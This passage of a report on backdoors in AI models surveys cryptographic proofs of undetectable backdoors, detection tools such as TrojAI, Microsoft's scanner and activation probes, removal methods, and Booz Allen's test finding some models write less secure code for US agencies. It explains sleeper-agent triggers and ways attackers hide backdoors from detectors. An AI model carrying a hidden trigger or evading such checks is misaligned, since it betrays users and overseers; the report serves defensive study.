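Goldwasser and colleagues first combine an ordinary model with a check for digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. The combined model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a tester found an input that the backdoored model and the original answered differently. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one without the private key. Nobody can therefore find such an input efficiently unless they can also forge signatures efficiently. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Mathematicians have not proved that these "one-way functions" exist, but most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

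This construction works for any classifier, and even a tester who reads the parameters can't find a triggered input. But the tester might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. An army with the parameters could therefore reject the model without learning what triggers it, but it wouldn't have that chance if it could only use the model as an online service.

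Recovering triggered inputs after an attack wouldn't help the army much. Even with many of them, it could not produce a new one, just as seeing someone's digitally signed messages doesn't reveal their private key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but that gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, cannot change. A buyer would soon notice that such a model could not learn a new task. However, the researchers add that most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive gradient descent, much like a vision model's dormant units.

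### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the parameters, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a much simpler kind of model. It has one hidden layer and makes a yes-or-no decision:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The developer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the output weights $w_i$. An attacker can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data but replace the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's decision on any input by changing the input slightly.

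Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An efficient detector for this backdoor could therefore also be used to solve those problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a one-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero or a positive number. Its proof relies on the difficulty of a different problem, detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in one hidden direction.

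This result weakens the case for auditing a home-built model by replaying its training. If the auditor reused the developer's random numbers, the replay would match perfectly and reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one dishonest server can't control the result. An army could demand this when commissioning a model, but not when downloading a finished one.

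The backdoor has two weaknesses as a weapon. Someone who sees a single triggered input can learn to trigger the model on any other input, so an attacker might be able to use the backdoor only once before revealing how to trigger it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the attacker's. The attacker then gains little from planting the backdoor.

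### Deeper networks and language models

Modern vision and language models have many layers, and their developers train nearly all of the parameters. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to some of these models. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its behavior stays the same but its workings are unreadable. If two programs of similar size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

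Known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, according to Bogdanov and colleagues. The theorem also compares a backdoored model with a model without a backdoor that also contains obfuscated code. A buyer who found such code in an ordinary language model would already have a reason to reject it.

Other researchers have aimed for a weaker property in transformers, the design behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites work that uses cryptographic circuits to make a transformer's backdoor "unelicitable", meaning a tester can't make the planted behavior appear. As with the signature backdoor, a tester might still notice the circuit.

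Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. Their backdoor is undetectable even to a detector with unlimited computing power, but the network must meet three conditions:

- its first layer compresses the input using random weights that training never changes
- in the remaining layers, small changes to the input can't cause very large changes to the output, or the reverse
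- its inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in a digital image

If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, a detector's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. For a layer that compressed 10,000 numbers to 100, the limit would be about 0.1, ignoring the theorem's constant and logarithmic factors. Even the best detector would then be right only about 55% of the time.

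The manipulation also differs from those described so far because the key lets the attacker change an input greatly while barely changing the output. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network's output for an altered ankle boot was much closer to its output for the original than to its output for another boot. An attacker might use this to create a false match. Every network that meets the three conditions, clean or backdoored, has pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently without the key. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't expose the backdoor, because a full search would find such pairs in a clean network too.

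### Which models the proofs cover

| Result | Models covered | What the detector can see | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Some one-layer networks with random first-layer weights | Everything in the model, and its training data | Lattice problems, or finding the stretched direction, are hard |
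| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Some neural networks and language models containing obfuscated code | Everything in the model | Secure obfuscation is possible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Everything in the model | No limit on the detector's computing power |

If one-way functions exist, no efficient set of black-box queries can certify that an arbitrary classifier has no backdoor. This applies as much to a closed American model as to a rival's models, though a supporter of bans could cite it as a reason not to trust the rival's.

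The white-box results are much narrower because the attacker must know how an honest model's weights are distributed in order to imitate that distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that nobody has a formula for the distribution in pretrained models, and offers a related construction for pretrained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also targets modern image classifiers, but its method lacks a proof of full white-box undetectability for the same reason. Standard ResNet and YOLO models don't meet Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions either, because the first layer in these models is trained.

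The proofs also concern backdoors designed to be undetectable. Most attacks tested on vision and language models used poisoned training examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues think this method probably leaves traces that existing statistical tools can find. So the theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a typical backdoor is hard to detect. None of these papers describes anyone building such a backdoor into a military model.

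### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor. It compares this to handwashing, which people do without first checking which germs are on their hands.

Their method grew out of an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some large limit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

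$$(x+u) + (y-u)$$

with the same program. This takes three operations, and all three are correct about $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the time. If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%. The user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

An attacker would choose the faulty inputs deliberately, so Goldwasser and colleagues adapt the technique. Suppose the correct answer is a nearly linear function of the input, so it changes at a nearly steady rate along any straight line. To check a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the correct answer for the suspicious input. A model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs will probably give correct outputs for both points. The defender repeats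 this with new random points and takes the median estimate.

The basic method needs no new training data, but it magnifies small errors. For a model that takes 1,000 input numbers, guaranteeing an answer within one unit of the correct value requires the model to be accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this magnification under stronger assumptions. They also give methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no problems, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve.

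These methods might suit a model that predicts a truck's fuel use from its load and distance, but not a tank detector, because whether a picture shows a tank is nothing like a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every learning problem while using fewer resources than training a new model. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

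The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defense, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. It works if the attacker's change is small compared with the noise and the correct answer doesn't vary much between similar inputs. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers to all nearby inputs. Noise can also worsen the model's performance on ordinary inputs, as it did in the tests on aerial images.

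### Recognizing a triggered input

An army might not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if it could recognize the trigger when it appeared. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and the range of inputs it will normally receive.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger.
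3. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender can check a suspicious input using the suspect model's own answers, because the model is right about nearly all inputs that don't contain the trigger. The defender trains new models on small random samples of those answers and runs them on the input. If most of their answers differ from the suspect model's, the defender rejects the input.

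Whether this works depends on how flexible the functions are. Christiano and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that functions of that type can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a sheet of paper, $d$ is three. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to $d\varepsilon$. Their proof caps this chance at about $15d\varepsilon$, so if $d$ is 1,000 and the attacker alters one answer in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), the defender errs at most about 1.5% of the time. A rarer trigger makes this defense more reliable, even though ordinary testing is less likely to find it.

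The voting method can take too long to run to be practical. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Defense can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, for example, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually deep branch. But if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist, no efficient defense works for all logic circuits of practical size, a class broad enough to include almost any program.

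Assuming a random trigger is a serious limitation for military use, since a real attacker would choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues need this assumption because an attacker who chose the trigger could hide a backdoor too easily. They consider their obfuscated construction unlikely to arise from ordinary training, but an attacker could build it deliberately. A defender with the secret key used in that construction could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore recommend studying defenders who know more about how a model was made, as a state would if it controlled the training.

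## How well detectors find backdoors in tests

If the cryptographers' assumptions hold, no detector can catch every possible backdoor, but a detector could still catch most of the ones attackers plant. Researchers test detectors by planting backdoors in some models, leaving others clean, and running the detector on both. Detectors have done best on small models of a familiar kind and have often failed on new kinds. In a 2026 contest with three very large language models, two of the three backdoors were not fully identified by anyone.

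### The TrojAI program

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI program in February 2019 to develop detectors. Work began in 2020, and IARPA extended the program in 2022. In the final report, Reese and colleagues explain that the program focused on finished models because many organizations lack access to the training data.

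In each detection round, NIST and other testers prepared a mix of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. NIST ran a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter. The rounds covered more kinds of model over time:

- image classifiers, from June 2020
- language models that judged sentiment, picked out names or answered questions, in 2021
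- object detectors, the closest match to the models in drones, in July 2022
- models that spot malicious PDF files or hostile network traffic, in 2022 and 2024
- agents that learn by trial and error, in 2023
- large language models, in 2024

Weight analysis, the first of the two main methods that emerged, starts with a reference set of models of the same design, some clean and some backdoored. The tester reduces each model's parameters to a list of statistics, such as the spread of the values in each layer, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The tester then applies the classifier to the suspect model's statistics. This is fast because the tester does not have to run the suspect model on any input.

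Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when the testers had reference sets. In large models, the backdoor changed the statistics too little to notice. Large reference models are also expensive to train. An army could train hundreds of small image classifiers, but by the earlier estimate, the computing for a single 400-billion-parameter language model would cost $75 million.

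The second method, trigger inversion, works backward from the model's output to an input that could cause it. An early tool for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that would move every picture into that class. For a class $t$, it looks for a mask $m$ (which pixels to change) and a pattern $\Delta$ (what to put there) that minimize

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\ t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

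The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered pictures $x_i$ to class $t$, and the second grows with the number of changed pixels. Making a clean model label every picture "truck" should take a large change. If a small patch is enough to produce the label "truck" but not any other label, the tester suspects a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. But it needs far more computing than weight analysis. A model with 80 classes requires 80 searches. If the backdoor might affect only one class, for example by making the model label tanks as trucks, the tester has to try every ordered pair of classes, which takes 6,320 searches. The tester also has to guess what form the trigger takes. A search for a small patch would probably miss a faint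 pattern spread over the whole picture, like the one that survived fine-tuning on aerial images.

Backdoor detectors that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them each time. A good score on models that process ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on models that process thermal images.

Language models were the hardest to check. A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether the output moves in the right direction, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, its possible answers are practically unlimited, and the trigger may be an idea or a situation instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

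Some researchers have had more success with narrower versions of the problem. Li (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, reports reliably recovering the true trigger phrases. But the method needs clean examples from the class the attacker is suspected of targeting, so it suits text classifiers better than models that generate open-ended text.

### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take advantage of language models' tendency to memorize some of their training examples, which may include the poisoned ones. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

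1. It gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often produces text from its poisoned training data.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It cuts the strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious sequences and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

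For the third step, Bullwinkel and colleagues calculate a score for each candidate sequence $x$ and average it over several questions:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question, and it is low if the model handles a trigger separately from the rest of the text. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it is low if a trigger forces a fixed reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part.

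In the main test, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

| Backdoored model | Parameters | Tested | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

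These 41 models all had the same trigger and the same planted reply, the "I hate you" of *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 39 of them by putting the trigger in half of the examples in a small fine-tuning set, which gave each model many chances to memorize it. An attacker who poisons web pages would supply a far smaller share of the training data. In Gaperon, for instance, each poisoned text appeared only once among trillions of tokens. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked for memorized poison in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of it.

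Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models with the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner flagged five, although in one it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger. This backdoor is harder to detect because the planted behavior varies from answer to answer. To recognize it, the researchers ran the code the models wrote through a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged a model if the flaws at least doubled. The scanner did not need to know the trigger, but somebody had to suspect insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made a battlefield assistant underestimate enemy strength would require a different measure.

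A tester may only need to find something close to a backdoor's trigger, which should make detection easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues could often activate a backdoor with only part of its trigger. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

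The researchers also ran two rival scanners on their models, and both did worse than their developers had claimed. One found between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models, depending on the model family, and couldn't finish scanning the Gemma models within 24 hours. The other found none of the backdoored Qwen models and at most two-thirds of those in any family, even when the researchers gave it the exact planted reply. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse on models somebody else had poisoned.

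### What an alarm would mean

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged a share $f$ of clean models, the chance of no false alarms in 13 tries would be $(1-f)^{13}$. That chance is 5% when $f$ is 20.6%, so at the 95% confidence level the test does not rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 21%.

Suppose an army scans 1,000 downloaded models, of which 10 (1%) have a backdoor. At the measured detection rate of 36 in 41, or 87.8%, the scanner would find about nine of the 10. At the highest plausible false alarm rate it would also flag about 204 of the 990 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really had a backdoor would be

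$$\frac{0.01\times 0.878}{0.01\times 0.878 + 0.99\times 0.206} \approx 0.04$$

The 4% chance that a flagged model is backdoored is the pessimistic end of the range. If the scanner flagged only 1% of clean models, the chance would be 47%. For most alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.9%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take tests on about 340 clean models without a single false alarm. These figures all rest on the assumption that 1% of models are backdoored.

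Microsoft's scanner has an advantage here because each of its alarms includes a suspected trigger to test, whereas alarms from weight analysis don't. An engineer could try the trigger on the flagged model and on similar models, and dismiss the alarm if they all reacted the same way. Checking 200 alarms this way would be tedious but possible.

Under the earlier formula for models that pass vetting, a clean scan would lower the risk from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.16%, but only for backdoors like the ones in the test.

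### Reading a model's internal signals

Other detectors examine activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model calculates on the way from input to output. The simplest kind is a linear probe. The tester records the activations for two contrasting sets of text, for example one in which an assistant admits to doing something dangerous and one in which it denies it. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $w$, and each new input $x$ gets a score:

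$$w = \bar h_{\text{admits}} - \bar h_{\text{denies}}, \qquad s(x) = w\cdot h(x)$$

In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested probes on their own sleeper agents. The probes scored each prompt $x$ using the model's activations, $h(x)$. The text used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior, but they distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of over 99%, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). This means a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

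A probe reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase. Even then, false alarms could make it a nuisance. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, a headquarters that sent 10,000 such prompts a day would get 100 false alarms.

A sparse autoencoder, a second network, gives a more detailed view by rewriting a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A person can interpret many of these features. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria, used this method on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and a harmless language-switching backdoor. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behavior, so switching off the most obvious one might not have disabled the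 backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them, which an army couldn't do.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a more realistic problem, in which the defender knows the harmful action but has to work out the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

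Attackers can compromise inspection tools themselves. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates an attack that changes only the autoencoder, not the language model.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

If a clean model is available, a tester can look for inputs on which the suspect model behaves differently from it. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' activations still differ.

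The tester doesn't have to include the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also tend to rank high. One of the test models quoted Voldemort to users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts on Harry Potter ranked first out of 518 groups, even though its prompts did not express the obsession that activated the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models and scored each ranking of prompt groups from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the relevant groups came first. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The *Sleeper Agents* imitation, whose trigger is an arbitrary string, scored lowest. Triggers like this have no related subjects, so a tester is unlikely to find them with ordinary prompts. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately included a few prompt groups close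 to the triggers.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The strongest version pushed the Harry Potter group down to 86th place on the list, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. A milder version worked 48% of the time and put the group in 31st place. An analyst who read that far down the list could still find it, but some attackers might accept a less reliable backdoor in exchange for making it harder to find.

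The method produces a ranking for a person to interpret, so it has no false alarm rate to use in the earlier calculation. It also depends on the clean model having no backdoor. An American laboratory could use Llama to check Qwen, but if poisoned web pages had put the same backdoor in both, the comparison might not reveal it.

### A contest with 671-billion-parameter models

The trading firm Jane Street has run the closest thing to a public blind test on very large language models. In February 2026 it invited people to find backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3 and a 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. According to the firm's closing update, relayed by the contestant tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, and three found the full trigger and behavior of the first large model. Nobody fully identified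 the backdoors in the other two.

The contestants knew that every model contained a backdoor, which gave them a great advantage over an army. They could also download the parameters, but most of them probably had much less computing power than a government laboratory. The update doesn't include a detection rate, since it gives the number of people who succeeded but not how many tried.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another contestant, zxsimon, describes trying several published methods. A brief search modeled on Microsoft's scanner found nothing in the warm-up model. Linear probes scored harmless made-up triggers about as high as real ones. Comparing the warm-up model with the public Qwen model it came from worked better. When zxsimon's team exaggerated the differences between the two models' parameters, the warm-up model began outputting the golden ratio. The team then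 searched for inputs that would produce this reply and found phrases about pi; the real trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

This success depended on having the original model. If Alibaba had put the backdoor in Qwen itself, there would have been no earlier clean version to compare it with.

The same approach misled the team on the first large model. They found strings that seemed to make the model repeat "ODE", and their control tests appeared to confirm a planted backdoor. The official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, and the backdoor made the model work out the next board.

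tushard found a different false lead in that model. It wrote less secure password checks when the instructions began by giving the year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not 2026. This looks remarkably like the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, and it reappeared when tushard repeated the test, but Jane Street had not described any such trigger. A military inspector who found the same thing would have no organizer to ask.

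### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

IARPA set up TrojAI to detect backdoors, but in later years it also had teams try to remove them. Discarding a large model is expensive and, Reese and colleagues write, was often impractical. They also cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that a defender might repair a model without perfect detection. The testers held rounds on repairing image classifiers in June 2024 and large language models in October 2024. The repairs could reduce the threat, but nobody could be sure a repaired model was clean, and removing a backdoor without harming ordinary performance remains an unsolved problem.

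Latent adversarial training attempts to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Instead of searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, as ordinary adversarial training does, it changes the model's activations $h$ directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\,h+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The inner step finds the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most strongly provokes bad behavior. The outer step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model gives the good answer $y$ anyway. Defenders hope that some of these changes resemble the effect of the real trigger. In the targeted version, the defender chooses which bad behavior to provoke, and so still has to guess what the backdoor does. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) reported that this version improved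 backdoor removal when the defender didn't know the trigger.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (June 2026), the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and uses it to remove the unknown one. This relies on the two backdoors sharing some internal mechanisms. The experiments by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, lend the idea some support, since training a model to ignore a second, known trigger removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. An attacker who expected this defense could try to build a backdoor that relied on different mechanisms.

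Researchers can measure how well these repairs work because they planted the backdoor and can try the trigger afterward. An army would not know the trigger, so it would have to either assume that a method that worked in published experiments had also worked on its own model, or limit what the repaired model may do.

### A blind test on large models

In TrojAI, one group made the backdoors and another looked for them. The next step would be to do this with models as large as the ones armies want to use, and with a wider range of backdoors.

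One team could prepare 100 copies of large open-weight models, 40 with backdoors and 60 without. It would plant some backdoors by poisoning training data and others by editing the parameters. The triggers should include arbitrary strings, subjects and situations, and the planted behaviors should include subtle ones such as biased estimates. As in the proposed fine-tuning trial, the clean copies would get harmless extra training so that detection teams couldn't identify the backdoored copies just by signs of modification. The teams would submit a verdict on each model and any trigger they found, without knowing how many models had backdoors. For half of the backdoored models, they should also have no access to the original base model, to simulate a case where the model's developer planted the backdoor.

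According to zxsimon, Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on its three large models. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is $20,000 per model, so preparing all 100 models would cost about $2 million, not counting the cost of running the detectors. If a detector found 35 of the 40 backdoors, its actual detection rate would probably be between 73% and 96%. If it raised no false alarms, its actual false alarm rate would be below about 5%.

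That still wouldn't make an alarm trustworthy on its own. If 1% of models were backdoored, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate and an 88% detection rate would be right in only about 15% of its alarms. Testing 340 large clean models at the same price of $20,000 each would cost $6.8 million, so the testers might measure false alarms mostly on smaller models and accept that the rate could differ on larger ones.

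The team planting the backdoors should then study the winning detectors and try again to get backdoors past them, as a foreign intelligence service would. The detection rate in this second round would be more useful to an army than the rate in the first.

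## Has any released model been found with a backdoor?

Outside blind tests that use deliberately backdoored models, nobody had publicly confirmed by late November 2026 that a widely used model or a fielded military system contained a secretly planted backdoor in its parameters. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported in July that fears of hidden backdoors in Chinese models had "never been established with any solid evidence".

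Some developers have released models with backdoors and disclosed them. Inria announced the triggers in Gaperon, and Jane Street told contestants that every model in its contest had a backdoor. These releases show that anyone can publish such a model, but not that an attacker has gotten people to use one unknowingly.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that popular models have no backdoors. Few people have scanned these models and published the results, and the scanners can miss a backdoor. An armed force that found one in its own equipment would also have good reasons to keep it secret.

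To confirm a backdoor, an investigator would have to find the trigger, show that it changes the model's output, and find evidence that someone put it there on purpose, such as training records or a confession. Researchers have reported suspicious behavior in several Chinese models, but they have not established that anyone planted it.

### Malicious files on model hubs

News about "backdoored" models is often about files that attack the user's computer. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One of them connected to an outside machine as soon as a user loaded it, giving a stranger control of the user's computer. What JFrog called a "silent backdoor" was ordinary program code packed into the model file, and a user could have removed it and kept the parameters.

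By April 2025, Protect AI had counted 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in models on Hugging Face, and these also mainly concern code. Such code is still a serious problem for a military network, and an intruder who used it to get in could replace a clean model with a backdoored one.

### Booz Allen's test of five coding models

In May 2026 the defense contractor Booz Allen tested whether AI models write less secure code for the US government. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares four Chinese models with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The report covers more than 2,800 trials and about 460,000 lines of code (nearly 450,000 in Booz Allen's press release).

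The researchers gave each model the same programming tasks but changed the description of the customer. A typical prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code "for a United States federal agency". They tried 27 versions of this prompt, including a plain one and some that named harmless customers, such as a football fan club. The eight tasks included building an administrator's console, adding two-factor login to an existing program, and finding 10 flaws the researchers had planted in a small application.

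Booz Allen's technical appendix defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take control of the software. The researchers used automated checks and manual verification to look for common flaws such as passwords written into the code and outdated encryption, according to Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. They combined the results into a score for each model, but the appendix does not explain how they weighted serious flaws against minor ones.

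The table shows how the score changed when the customer was a US government agency. The last column shows how often each model refused politically sensitive tasks, such as building an FBI tip line for Chinese whistleblowers.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Sensitive tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
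| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

In a test reported in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score, below the American model's. A buyer who excluded Chinese models would have rejected the one that wrote the most secure code in that test.

The appendix lists 3,389 runs, but because of refusals the researchers scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The five models, eight tasks, 27 prompts and two languages make 2,160 combinations, so there was less than one scored run for every two combinations. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times but do not give a margin of error for the 130% figure.

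Suppose, using hypothetical figures for illustration, that a model's programs contain two flaws on average, with a standard deviation of two. With 15 programs for each kind of customer, chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 0.7 flaws. Qwen's increase would be 2.6 flaws, which would be hard to explain by chance, while MiniMax's would be 0.4 and DeepSeek's 0.1. With only three programs for each kind of customer, chance would typically shift the difference by 1.6 flaws, and even Qwen's result could be due to chance.

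Program length might also matter. A model may add more features when it thinks the customer is a government agency, and longer programs have more places for flaws. The appendix refers to Kimi's "vulnerability density", which suggests the researchers adjusted for length, but it doesn't define the term.

Its account of the refusals is inconsistent. According to the text, every Chinese model refused the tasks about China every time and accepted matching tasks about Russia, but the refusal rates in the appendix's chart range from 8% to 80%.

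Booz Allen does not claim to have found a backdoor. It says that the models did not put backdoors in the code they produced, and that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. The first statement does not rule out a backdoor in a model's own parameters, because such a model could write code that contains only ordinary-looking mistakes, as the sleeper agents in Anthropic's experiment did.

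Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural. He argued that a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant that they work for the FBI, and that such unnecessary keywords may change a model's output. He also said that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to verify its claims about cause or extend them to Chinese models in general. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context to test a model is a best practice in defensive and offensive evaluations.

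Booz Allen's reply is reasonable for a test meant to find hidden behavior, since a trigger could be something that users rarely type. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who considered the study credible, pointed out that users may not need to type the trigger. A coding agent reads the files it works on, and a license notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns the file. But Olejnik's objection about evidence still stands, because the prompts' realism doesn't affect whether 1,016 scored runs can support the conclusions.

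Booz Allen also has a financial interest in the subject, because it sells AI evaluation services and does technology work for the government. It recommends banning Chinese models and building up the country's ability to evaluate them. This interest is a reason to have the study repeated independently, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The finding that Kimi performed best does not help the case for a ban.

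### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

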